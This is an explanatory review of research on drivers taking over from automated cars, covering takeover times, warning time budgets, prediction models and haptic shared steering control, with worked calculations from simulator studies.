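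The choice also matched their usual driving. On other drives, often on an earlier day, the participants had driven by hand behind another car. Those who had kept a longer distance from it slowed down more after taking over and tended to leave a larger margin before the roadworks. These correlations were moderate, at about 0.45 in magnitude. The time each person took to change lanes by hand correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the time the same manoeuvre took after a takeover. The researchers had expected behaviour to depend on skill when the time budget was short and on style when it was long, but the correlations with manual driving were about equally strong for every budget.

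Motivation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) reports an average difference of only 0.10 seconds in the six experiments that compared age groups. The groups were far apart in age, and one experiment compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Reactions slow with age, but older drivers may make up for this by being more cautious and less absorbed in another task.

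Across all the experiments, older groups tended to have longer takeover times, but experiments with older participants also tended to involve less urgent situations, which could account for some of this. Results also vary between individual experiments. In moderately dense traffic, older drivers in Körber and colleagues' experiment took 3.41 seconds and younger drivers took 3.32. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), drivers were reading and had little reason to hurry, and the older ones took 4.33 seconds against 3.61 for the younger ones. The older drivers may have chosen to take their time or found it harder to switch from reading to driving, but the average doesn't show which.

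Some delays occur because the driver can't take over any sooner. A driver whose eyes are closed has to open them to see the road, and a driver holding a tablet has to put it down. The newspaper readers' delays are harder to classify, because a reader may need time to refocus on the road or may choose to finish the sentence first.

Testing the same driver with different deadlines can separate the two explanations. If she takes over in 10 seconds when she has a minute but in 3 seconds when she has 7 seconds, she chose most of the delay in the first case. The difference matters for safety because a more urgent warning can hurry a driver who is waiting but may do little for one who cannot act sooner.

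### Takeover times in real cars

Only five of the 129 experiments used real cars, three on roads and two on test tracks, according to Martens and Zhang. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not produce reliably different takeover times. But they grouped real cars with the most realistic simulators, so this result is weak evidence about takeover times on real roads. They suspect that people in simulators feel less at risk and so hurry less.

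Data from companies that test automated cars on public roads seem to support this suspicion. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed the companies' disengagement reports, which record occasions when a test driver took over or the automation switched off. Liang and colleagues summarise the results. The 1,143 cases came from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of the 2.72 seconds in the pooled experiments. (The four manufacturers cannot have counted equally in this figure, since their simple average would be at least 1.4 seconds. Most of the cases must have come from the quicker ones.)

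But the companies' test drivers are trained to watch the road and are at work, while many of the participants in the experiments were reading or playing a game. Zhang and colleagues' model allows a fairer comparison. For an urgent takeover at Level 2, by a driver who hears a warning and has no visual task, its coefficients give:

e^(1.062 − 0.213 − 0.466) ≈ 1.5 seconds

This is much closer to 1.14 seconds. Attention may therefore explain more of the gap than the use of a simulator does. Training or differences in how the companies timed their drivers could account for the rest. The disengagement reports are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter reading a book would take over.

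Rydström and colleagues (2022) studied non-emergency takeovers on the road. Liang and colleagues list that study among those that found right-skewed takeover times, so the long tail of slow drivers also appears outside simulators.

More recent tests of real cars have measured how early the warning comes instead of how quickly the driver responds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (*Sensors*, 2025) reported on two cars in situations that their lane keeping could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both are shorter than any of the 520 averages. The paper compares them with 2.72 seconds, which it calls the minimum time generally considered necessary for a safe takeover. That figure is an average of averages, so many drivers will need longer. A driver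 in either car would have had to notice the problem before the warning came.

### Predicting how long one driver will take

If a car could predict how long its driver would need to take over, it could alert that driver early enough. Researchers have predicted average takeover times more successfully than individual drivers' times.

Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained machine-learning software on the data behind the 129-study analysis and identified seven features that together gave the best predictions. The predictions were off by about half a second on average, according to Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*. Because the data consisted of group averages, the software could predict how long a group of people would take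 under given conditions, but not which of them would be faster or slower.

Other software predicts takeover times for individual drivers, but only roughly. Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) built a system that sorted takeovers into those under 3 seconds, those between 3 and 7, and those over 7, and it was right 93 per cent of the time. If drivers have 7 seconds to take over, the middle category includes both a driver with nearly 4 seconds to spare and one with almost none.

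In 2025, Liang and colleagues tried to predict how long each takeover would take. Their 57 participants drove in a fixed simulator at Delft University of Technology and had 7 seconds to avoid two crashed cars on a motorway. Each person took over nine times, with different amounts of traffic and memory tasks of varying difficulty. After each takeover, they rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. The researchers called the difference between the two ratings "perceived spare capacity". They also recorded 13 characteristics of each driver, including age, driving experience, trust in the automation and attitude to risk. After exclusions, they had 479 takeovers to analyse.

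| Information used for the prediction | Average error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Perceived spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

The 13 characteristics were almost useless by themselves. Adding perceived spare capacity helped, but left most of the variation unexplained. By another measure, which gives more weight to large misses, the best model had a typical error of 1.21 seconds, compared with about 1.31 for guessing the overall average every time.

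Liang and colleagues nevertheless call predictions based on spare capacity reliable. They base this partly on a striking result. When they averaged the takeover times of everyone who had reported the same spare capacity, the averages fell almost on a straight line, with a correlation of −0.98:

Average takeover time = 3.01 − (0.33 × perceived spare capacity)

The line describes average takeover times well, but individual times were scattered widely around it. For single takeovers, the correlation between predicted and actual times was only about 0.4. This figure is the relevant one because a car has to deal with a single driver.

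Participants also rated their spare capacity after each takeover, too late for a car to use the ratings for prediction. The takeover itself could have affected the ratings, since a driver who had just reacted slowly might have felt less capable. A car could try to estimate spare capacity in advance, but driver characteristics, traffic and the memory task together explained 39 per cent of the variation in it, so the car would be basing its prediction on an uncertain estimate.

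Sensors could provide more immediate information. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues rate sensors that detect hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals as widely validated. They describe cameras that follow the driver's eyes as ready for use in one passage and still emerging in another. Wearable devices that measure signals such as heart rate are sensitive to noise and movement. What the driver knows about the road may also help predict her response, though a car would have to infer this from outward signs. According to Liang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2024) included situation awareness among the 18 features in their prediction model.

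Better sensors may not remove all the error, because a person's reaction speed varies. De Winter and colleagues note that a single reaction time is an unreliable measure of a person, and that researchers need to average several to make a reasonable prediction. If takeovers are rare, a car would need a long time to record enough reaction times.

If a car allowed only the predicted median takeover time, about half of all drivers would need longer, so it should add a safety margin. If the prediction errors were normally distributed and as large as those of Liang and colleagues' best model, the car would have to add about 2 seconds to each prediction to give 95 per cent of drivers enough time just to begin acting. The long tail of slow drivers could make the necessary margin larger.

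## Why handoffs under time pressure go badly

Drivers who have less time to take over usually start sooner, but they don't drive better. Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, found that drivers with shorter notice took over faster but less well. Researchers who vary how much time drivers get therefore need to measure the quality of the takeover as well as its speed. Signs of a poor takeover include crashes, hard braking, sharp steering, a short time to collision, and a lane change without a look in the mirror.

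Some researchers choose a time budget mainly by how quickly drivers respond. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* justifies a budget of 5 seconds partly because drivers can begin to respond within it. In that experiment, timing ended when the driver pressed a "takeover" button, but a driver can press a button in good time and still hit the obstacle.

Measures of takeover quality can also conflict. According to Liang and colleagues, one 2016 study treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues (2018) objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. A driver who brakes to a halt stays well clear of the obstacle in front, but the car behind may hit her.

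### Five seconds or seven before a crash

*Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) made 7 seconds a common time budget. The researchers tested 49 BMW employees in a moving simulator. Thirty-two rode in an automated car while doing a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The other 17 drove the same route by hand with no second task.

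The automated car travelled at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway, behind a vehicle that hid the road ahead. After about 14 minutes, that vehicle swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash. At the same moment, the car sounded a tone and showed a symbol to request a takeover. The crash was 5 seconds away for half the drivers and 7 seconds away for the rest. They could stop in their lane or steer into the middle lane, which Gold and colleagues had kept free. Each driver faced the crash only once, so nobody could improve with practice.

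Drivers with the shorter time budget reacted faster. Those who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, compared with 3.10 seconds for those with the longer budget. The average time to the first steering input was 2.27 seconds with the shorter budget and 3.65 seconds with the longer one.

Drivers in the 5-second group were also more likely to brake, and they checked their mirrors less. Three of the 15 analysed stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues measured the strongest acceleration in each takeover, combining braking and sideways movement.

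| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Average peak acceleration (m/s²) | 6.81 | 5.67 | 2.89 | 1.78 |

The difference between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that a shorter time budget harms quality comes mainly from the drivers' choice of manoeuvre and their mirror checks, in a sample of 28 people. The gap between automated and manual driving is statistically reliable at both budgets. Even with two more seconds, people who had been looking at a screen did not perform as well as people who had been driving all along.

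### Where the two extra seconds went

Liang and colleagues report that takeovers in this experiment took an average of 2.10 seconds with the 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with the 7-second budget. A car at 120 km/h travels about 70 metres in the first time and 96 metres in the second.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the crash at the request | 167 m | 233 m |
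| Average takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Distance covered before the driver acts | 70 m | 96 m |
| Takeover buffer | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Distance left | 97 m | 137 m |

Two extra seconds of time budget added only about 1.2 seconds, or 40 metres, to the average buffer, because drivers took about 0.8 seconds longer to act.

Drivers who had more time to take over did not necessarily waste it. Gold and colleagues found that these drivers did every step of the response later, from first glancing away from the screen to using the indicator. An extra half second is well spent on a mirror check, but not on finishing another task. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median driver takes another 2.1 to 3.5 seconds without time pressure, depending on the other task.

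The extra buffer matters most if the driver decides to stop. To stop in time, she needs constant braking of *v*² / 2*d*, where *v* is her speed and *d* is the distance left. That is 5.7 m/s² with 97 metres left and 4.1 m/s² with 137 metres. Full emergency braking on a dry road gives roughly 8 to 10 m/s², so the average driver in either group could stop. A driver who acted one second later than average would need only 5.4 m/s² with the 7-second budget, but 8.8 m/s² with the 5-second budget, which is full emergency braking from the first instant.

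Drivers do not always use two-fifths of any extra time before acting. Liang and colleagues list average takeover times from several other experiments that tested more than one time budget, including work by Clark and Feng (2017), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024). Dividing the increase in takeover time by the increase in budget gives the share of the extra time that drivers used.

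| Experiment | Change in budget | Change in average takeover time | Share of extra time used before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 to 7 s | 2.10 to 2.89 s | 40% |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 to 7 s | 2.07 to 2.98 s | 23% |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4 to 8 s | 2.28 to 2.80 s | 13% |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5 to 8 s | 2.05 to 2.45 s | 13% |
| Huang and Pitts | 4 to 7 s | 1.75 to 1.79 s | 1% |
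| Clark and Feng | 4.5 to 7.5 s | 2.07 to 1.91 s | None |

The 2013 experiment has the highest share of the six. In the others, most or all of the extra time went into the buffer, so a longer time budget may help more than the best-known calculation suggests.

Huang and Pitts' result also helps to explain why quality suffers. Their drivers took over less well with the shorter time budget, even though they started to act only 0.04 seconds apart on average under the two budgets. The difference in quality therefore probably arose because drivers had only 2.25 seconds left to complete the manoeuvre instead of 5.21, rather than because they rushed the start.

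### When the automation switches off at once

In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the automation kept driving until the person braked or steered. Mok, Johns and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency, Automation Off*, tested a harsher case, in which the automation failed and nothing was driving the car until the person reacted. Thirty people were watching a video in a simulator when the automation failed 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. Liang and colleagues give the car's speed as 72 km/h, which puts the hazard 40, 100 or 160 metres away.

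Few of the drivers with 2 seconds to take over got past the hazard safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did. Drivers with 2 seconds also rated the car less trustworthy.

An earlier version of the experiment used the same three intervals with 27 people who had no video and mostly watched the road. The hazard was a bend where roadworks closed one lane and the lane markings disappeared, so drivers had to steer between two rows of traffic pylons. A voice announced that the automation was off, and the driver had control from the first word. Of the nine drivers given 2 seconds, one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. All 18 drivers given 5 or 8 seconds stayed in their lane.

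Although the groups were small, this pattern would be unlikely by chance. If three failures fell at random among 27 drivers, the probability that all three would be in the 2-second group is:

(9 / 27) × (8 / 26) × (7 / 25) ≈ 0.03

The summary of the earlier experiment also uses "few" for the drivers who coped with 2 seconds, although six of the nine stayed in their lane. The word "few" in the summary of the video experiment therefore doesn't reliably show how many people failed.

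The first three extra seconds made a large difference, but the next three made much less. In the earlier version, steering was not reliably steadier with 8 seconds than with 5, but drivers felt much more comfortable (8.7 compared with 5.2 on a ten-point scale). These results support choosing 8 seconds over 5 for comfort, but not for success in the bend.

The experiment establishes that 2 seconds is too short. Drivers in the experiments above typically took about 2 seconds to make their first input, so many would reach the hazard just as they began to act. The experiment doesn't show that 5 seconds is enough on a motorway, because its drivers had to follow a marked path instead of choosing between lanes, and they were travelling at only 72 km/h. Braking distance rises with the square of the speed, so a car at 72 km/h needs only 36 per cent of the distance to stop that it needs at 120 km/h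 with the same braking.

### From three seconds to a minute

Wu and colleagues tested four time budgets, from 3 to 15 seconds, at 60 km/h. The buffers and distances below are calculated from the average takeover times that Liang and colleagues report.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Average buffer | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s | 16 m |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s | 67 m |
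| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s | 126 m |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s | 199 m |

With 3 seconds of warning, the average driver had less than a second left after taking over. If a stationary obstacle blocked the lane, she would have to brake at about 9 m/s² to stop in time, even at this modest speed. With 7 seconds, she could stop comfortably. With longer warnings, takeover times stayed between about 3 and 3.5 seconds, so drivers still had nearly all the extra time left after taking over.

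Liang and colleagues list 15 seconds as the time budget this study supports. That was the longest budget tested, so the experiment cannot show whether 20 seconds would have been better or worse. Judging by its title, the study was about trust, so the 15-second budget may reflect what drivers found reassuring as well as what they needed to avoid a crash.

Wan and Wu (2018) tested the widest range of time budgets (3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds), with various non-driving tasks. They wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and judged 10 seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that longer budgets reduce accidents, but that the benefit levels off. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* also associates requests made 10 to 60 seconds ahead with safer takeovers.

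Reading from the study's graphs, Liang and colleagues put average takeover times at about 2 to 3 seconds across this whole range. That is surprisingly short, since drivers with the minute-long countdown in Zhang and colleagues' data took almost 20 seconds. Drivers may delay more when a display shows how much time they have, whereas a driver who hears only a tone cannot tell whether the hazard is 10 or 60 seconds away.

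Other experiments put the ideal time budget between 6 and 30 seconds, depending on what they measured. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises three of them. Sanghavi and colleagues found that reactions were fastest with 3 seconds but safest and least demanding with 7. Shi and colleagues found the best overall reactions with 6 seconds, while Tan and Zhang found the best situation awareness with 16 to 30. These results need not conflict, because a driver can avoid a crash well before she understands all the traffic around her.

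### Does haste cause the bad driving?

Researchers often explain poor takeovers by a chain of events, though the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. A driver with little time acts before she understands the traffic. She brakes hard or swerves sharply because she has not had time to consider anything gentler. If she responds slowly, she may reach the hazard before doing either. Even if she responds promptly, she reaches it while her steering is still unsteady.

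Drivers act before they know much about the traffic. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, they first braked or steered after 2 to 3 seconds, about as long as Lu and colleagues' viewers needed just to place cars in the right lanes. Only a minority of Gold and colleagues' drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, with either time budget, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision in either group. The researchers did not track the manual drivers' eyes, so they could not tell whether those drivers would have checked more often.

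A comparison with the manual drivers suggests that awareness matters as well as time. Manual drivers with a 5-second budget acted after 1.23 seconds on average, leaving about 3.8 seconds to avoid the crash. (This average comes from only four people because it excludes one driver who moved before the crash was visible.) Automated drivers with a 7-second budget had about 4.1 seconds left when they acted, yet their average peak acceleration was 5.67 m/s², about twice the manual drivers' 2.89. If time were all that mattered, the automated drivers should have driven at least as gently. They had probably also lost something by handing over control, such as knowledge of the traffic or the feel of the steering.

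The idea that a deadline forces drivers into violent manoeuvres is harder to support. A simple model of a smooth lane change assumes that sideways acceleration rises and falls in one direction, then does the same in the other. To move 3.5 metres sideways in *T* seconds, the car needs a peak acceleration of:

2π × 3.5 / *T*²

This gives 2.6 m/s² for a buffer of 2.90 seconds and 1.3 m/s² for one of 4.11 seconds, so drivers who acted at the average moment still had time for a fairly gentle lane change. Gold and colleagues measured peaks of 6.8 and 5.7 m/s², more than two and more than four times as high. Those peaks are closer to what a driver would need to stop before the crash, and most drivers in both groups braked.

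Braking can be a sensible choice for a driver who doesn't yet know whether the next lane is free, although Gold and colleagues treat it as a sign that drivers had too little time. Suppose a driver is 97 metres from a crash, which she would reach in 2.9 seconds at her current speed. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s² gives her about 0.8 seconds more to look in the mirror, and slows the impact to about 66 km/h if she does nothing else. The risk is mainly to the people behind her, and the experiment did not test whether a following car could have stopped.

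Slow responders clearly run out of time when they have 2 or 3 seconds to take over, but it is less clear how many do with 5 or 7. Drivers hurry under pressure, which seems to bring the slower ones closer to the rest. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of braking times was 0.66 seconds with the longer time budget and 0.34 with the shorter one, and the spread of steering times also halved. An engineer who used the long tail of slow drivers from a relaxed experiment to predict behavior in an emergency would therefore expect too many failures. But a test of 15 alert people cannot establish how often a driver is unable to hurry.

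Unsteady steering has the least support as an explanation for the effect of the time budget. Merat and colleagues' drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle, longer than almost every budget in these experiments. Unsteadiness could make all such takeovers harder, but it cannot easily explain why drivers with 5 seconds did so much better than drivers with 2, since neither group had time to settle. In the earlier version of Mok and colleagues' experiment, the steering wheel moved more when drivers had only 2 seconds, but a driver who enters a bend late has to make larger corrections even with a perfect feel for the steering.

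Researchers could test this step by giving all drivers the same time budget and the same view of the road, but letting only half of them steer for a minute shortly before the handoff. If that half then avoided the hazard more smoothly, their recent practice at the wheel would be the likely reason.

### Practised drivers and staged crashes

Practice can make up for some of the lost time, so an experienced driver may meet a deadline that a beginner would miss. Zhang and colleagues found that people gain one second by their second takeover. The same gain would raise the average driver's buffer in the 5-second group from 2.9 to 3.9 seconds, almost as large an increase as two extra seconds of budget produced.

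It is less certain that practice improves the manoeuvre itself, since Merat and colleagues' drivers still steered unsteadily in later handoffs.

The results may also understate how well drivers do if they glance up now and then. Gold and colleagues hid the crash until the moment of the request, and excluded four drivers using automation who had noticed it early. Excluding them was reasonable because the researchers wanted to study fully distracted drivers.

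Other parts of the set-up made the task easier than it might be on a road. The middle lane was always free, so a driver who changed lanes without looking would not hit another car. Before the test, the drivers had also practised switching the automation on and off, and had seen and heard the takeover request. Gold and colleagues warn that the accelerations were simulated and may differ from those in a real car. These experiments are therefore better evidence that very short time budgets are dangerous than of how many people would crash at a given budget.

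The suitable time budget for a handoff also depends on the car's speed. Liang and colleagues report that Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. A slower car needs less time to stop, so the same 7 seconds gives its driver more time to spare.

### Can a warning come too early?

Liang and colleagues argue that carmakers can also give drivers too much notice. They propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. Outcomes are poor when the budget is much shorter than the time the driver needs, improve as it grows, and gradually get worse after a peak.

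In the experiments, drivers did better when they had more time to take over, but the gains levelled off. Drivers with 5 seconds did much better than drivers with 2, and several researchers found further gains up to 7, 10 or 15 seconds. Damböck and colleagues (2012) found that almost all drivers with 8 seconds did as well as people who had not handed over control, and Wan and Wu found that giving drivers a very long time to take over brought little further improvement in safety.

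There is much less evidence for the falling side of the curve. "Outcome" here combines safety with drivers' comfort and satisfaction, and Liang and colleagues assume that safety stays high beyond the peak. The curve falls because they expect an early takeover to be inefficient and annoying, not because they expect drivers with a minute's notice to crash more often than drivers with 10 seconds.

Even the claim about annoyance has weak support. Liang and colleagues cite the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, who tested nothing longer than 7 seconds and found that drivers needed more time. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older people about their experience and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15, so any peak in satisfaction for that group must lie above 15 seconds.

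False alarms are a more serious concern for safety. If a driver looks up at a takeover request and sees an empty road, she may decide the car has made a mistake and go back to her film. Liang and colleagues take this concern from Huang and Pitts, whose experiment compared only 4 and 7 seconds and so cannot have tested very early requests. There is a hint of the problem in the earlier version of Mok and colleagues' experiment, where some drivers with 8 seconds said they had been confused about why the automation had switched off, because they could not yet see the roadworks. All of them still drove through safely, but they could not ignore the request because the car was no longer steering.

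For a proper test, researchers would need to give drivers many early requests over weeks, rather than in a single session, and record whether the drivers began to delay or ignore them. They would also need to separate early requests from false ones, since a driver who always meets the hazard half a minute after the warning may learn to trust it.

Liang and colleagues also present the inverted U as a qualitative relationship, without numbers, and as a starting point for research. They expect the peak to move with the driver and the situation. They suggest combining measures such as time to collision, workload and comfort into one score, with weights that depend on the designer's goals or the drivers' preferences. But an example with invented scores out of 100 shows that the choice of weights can create or remove the peak.

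| Time budget | Safety | Convenience | Equal weights | Safety only | Convenience counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 60 | 90 | 75 | 60 | 84 |
| 15 s | 90 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 82 |
| 45 s | 90 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 58 |

With equal weights, the best time budget is 15 seconds and the scores form an inverted U. If only safety counts, the score rises as the budget grows and then stays level. If convenience counts four times as much as safety, the shortest budget scores highest. Researchers would therefore have to fix the weights before running an experiment, or they could choose weights that put the peak almost anywhere.

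*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports that buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best safety and comfort in one simulator experiment. These buffers are longer than the average in either of Gold and colleagues' groups.

For a carmaker, the exact position of the peak may matter less than the fact that a request a few seconds too late can cause a crash, while one a few seconds too early mostly inconveniences the driver. Liang and colleagues suggest looking for a range of time budgets that work well enough for most drivers, and on this evidence a carmaker should aim for the longer end of that range.

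But the car cannot always give that much notice. It can announce a motorway exit minutes ahead, but it can warn of a crash only once its sensors detect it, and Gold and colleagues point out that sensor range limits the time available. At 120 km/h, the car must recognise the problem from 333 metres away to give 10 seconds' warning, and from 500 metres away to give 15. In their experiment, another vehicle hid the crash until it was 167 or 233 metres away, so a better sensor behind the same windscreen would not have detected it sooner.

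## Sharing the steering continuously instead of switching

A car cannot always warn its driver earlier, but designers can make the transfer of control more gradual. Traded control gives the driver all the steering at once, whereas haptic shared control can transfer it gradually. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argue that drivers should keep final authority, continuously feel what the automation is doing, and be able to take on more or less of the work without a sudden switch. They think a motorized steering wheel is a promising way to achieve this.

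### Two torques on one wheel

The motor's torque and the driver's add together to turn the wheel. Engineers often program the motor to behave like a spring. The automation calculates the best steering angle for the next moment, and the motor pulls the wheel towards it, harder the further away the wheel is. Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, used a weak spring. If a driver held the wheel 10 degrees from the automation's angle, the motor pushed back with about 0.2 newton metres. Its maximum was 0.82 newton metres, which at the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across is a force equal to the weight of about 440 grams.

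A driver who feels the automation push the wheel can relax and let it turn, tense her arms to hold it still, or turn it further. She doesn't have to press a button to change who is steering. She can also feel the automation begin a turn before she sees the car change direction.

A stiff spring keeps the car close to the automation's path, but the driver has to work hard to correct a mistake. A weak spring lets her overrule the automation easily but gives her little help. Abbink and colleagues found that researchers had mostly chosen the stiffness by trial and error.

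Griffiths and Gillespie measured the benefit and the drawback of such help. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle along the centreline of a winding road at 15 mph (24 km/h), with and without the motor. Each drive had 30 obstacles on the centreline. The automation could follow the road but could not detect the obstacles, so it pulled the vehicle towards them. Between obstacles, drivers' average error in following the centreline was 30 per cent smaller with the motor's help. But they hit 2.8 per cent of the obstacles, compared with 0.57 per cent when they steered alone.

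In another test, the screen stayed blank except for one-second glimpses, which drivers requested by pressing a key. They requested 29 per cent fewer glimpses when the motor helped, so they could evidently follow the road partly by feel. But they also hit 6.4 per cent of the obstacles with the motor's help, compared with 1.8 per cent without it. Help with one part of the driving can therefore make drivers worse at the part the automation cannot do.

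### What a change in β does

The strength of the automation does not have to stay the same throughout a drive. Luo and colleagues multiply the automation's torque by a number, β, before adding it to the driver's:

Total torque = human torque + (β × automation torque)

Suppose the driver applies 1.0 newton metre of leftward torque to the steering wheel, and the automation applies 0.8 to the right. If we ignore the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, the result depends on β.

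| β | Automation's share | Total torque |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 to the right | 0.92 to the left |
| 1 | 0.80 to the right | 0.20 to the left |
| 1.9 | 1.52 to the right | 0.52 to the right |

With β at 0.1, the driver hardly notices the automation, but at 1.9 the wheel turns against her, and she would need more than 1.52 newton metres of torque to turn it left. If both pushed left, a higher β would save her effort instead. Changing β does not alter the automation's target path, so a high value is useful only if that path is good.

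### Five ways to drive past an obstacle

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), a University of Michigan study funded by the US Army, compared sharing with two kinds of switching. Eleven people, aged 23 to 40 and all but one of them men, steered a simulated HMMWV. The truck travelled at a constant 36 km/h along an 850-metre track with nine bends. Ten round obstacles, each 2 metres across, stood on the centreline. Each came into view 40 metres ahead, which gave drivers about 4 seconds to steer round it before returning to the centreline.

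On every run, the driver could not see two of the ten obstacles, and the automation could not detect another two. The researchers called these human faults and automation faults. Drivers knew both would occur, but not where.

The experiment compared five modes. In manual control the driver steered alone, and in automatic control the automation did. In "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over, and she pressed it again to hand control back. In "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over with a strong torque. She then steered back to the centreline herself. In haptic shared control, the driver kept both hands on the wheel and steered together with the automation throughout, with the motor at the same settings as in Autopilot.

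Each person drove three 90-second runs in every mode except the automatic one. When either the person or the automation drove alone, they hit every obstacle they could not detect and no others, which came to 20 per cent of the obstacles in both cases. All three combined modes did much better.

| | Active Safety | Autopilot | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits when both could detect the obstacle (of 198) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
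| Hits when the driver could not see it (of 66) | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Hits when the automation could not detect it (of 66) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All hits (of 330) | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| Average deviation from the centreline while passing | 2.74 m | 2.63 m | 2.48 m |
| Distance from the obstacle when the swerve began | 10.5 m | 10.4 m | 11.3 m |

(The last two rows cover only the obstacles that the truck avoided.)

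Active Safety performed worst with obstacles the driver could not see. When the automation turned the wheel to avoid one, drivers often resisted because the road looked empty. But drivers avoided every obstacle that the automation missed, because they were already steering.

Autopilot had the opposite weakness, which appeared in the steering but not in the number of collisions. When the automation missed an obstacle, drivers needed time to notice and press the button. On average, they began to swerve 8.3 metres from the obstacle, compared with 11 metres in Active Safety, and they swung out further.

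Haptic shared control had no comparable weak point, which is the best argument for it, since nobody knows in advance whether the driver or the automation will miss the next hazard. The evidence that it beats Autopilot is weaker. The gap between 6 and 10 collisions could easily be chance, and the three modes did not differ reliably in total collisions. Only Active Safety's 19 clearly stand out. Drivers began to swerve reliably earlier with haptic sharing than with Autopilot, but by less than a tenth of a second. They also stayed 15 centimetres closer to the centreline. Bhardwaj and colleagues regard this as more efficient steering, but it also means passing closer to the obstacle.

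Drivers who shared control were still not fully alert to the automation's mistakes. With haptic sharing, they swerved later and wider around obstacles that the automation had missed than around others. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that drivers waited for the automation to act, and that the motor was too strong. Combining the human and the automation also created new errors. Across the three combined modes, the truck hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both could detect, although neither had hit any such obstacles when driving alone.

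Faults were far more common than they would be on a road. Each 90-second run contained four, and drivers had no other task, so they had good reason to stay alert. Active Safety might also do better in a vehicle that can turn its road wheels without turning the steering wheel, because the driver could not block the manoeuvre by holding the steering wheel still.

The Michigan team also wanted to use haptic sharing for remotely driven vehicles. The Automotive Research Center's *Quantifying the Benefits of Haptic Shared Control for Remotely Controlled and Semi-Automated Ground Vehicles* describes a small off-road vehicle whose steering wheel is linked to another at a ground station. A person on board stands in for the automation, and the remote driver feels that person's steering through the wheel. The link could restore some of the feel that soldiers lose when they drive a robot remotely, but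 not the sensation of tilting or sinking.

### Matching the automation's strength to the driver's workload

Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the motor's settings fixed during each run. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the automation's strength from moment to moment, because a soldier busy searching for threats may need more help than one watching the road.

Their software sets β from three measurements. It estimates the driver's workload from 4 seconds of eye movements, calculates how much of that time she spent looking at the road, and measures how hard she is pushing the wheel. If her workload is moderate and she is watching the road, β falls from about 1 to 0.1 as she pushes harder, on the assumption that she knows what she is doing. If she is overloaded, β stays at about 1 however hard she pushes, and it rises to 1.9 if she is looking only at her other task. The software smooths the workload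 and gaze estimates over a second, because a sudden change in steering could roll the heavy truck over.

Of the study's 24 participants, 12 tested this system and the other 12 provided data to train the workload estimator. All 24 steered a simulated HMMWV at a fixed 15 mph (24 km/h) while checking sets of four images for threats. The researchers varied the workload by showing a new set every 1.5 or 6.5 seconds. They compared the adaptive system with one that kept β at 1.

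| Average result | New images every 1.5 s, fixed β | New images every 1.5 s, adaptive β | New images every 6.5 s, fixed β | New images every 6.5 s, adaptive β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centreline | 0.36 m | 0.28 m | 0.26 m | 0.21 m |
| Driver's torque | 0.73 N m | 0.36 N m | 0.79 N m | 0.30 N m |
| Workload rating | 14.0 to 14.1 in both | 14.0 to 14.1 in both | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Correct answers on threats | 91.9% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 94.3% |

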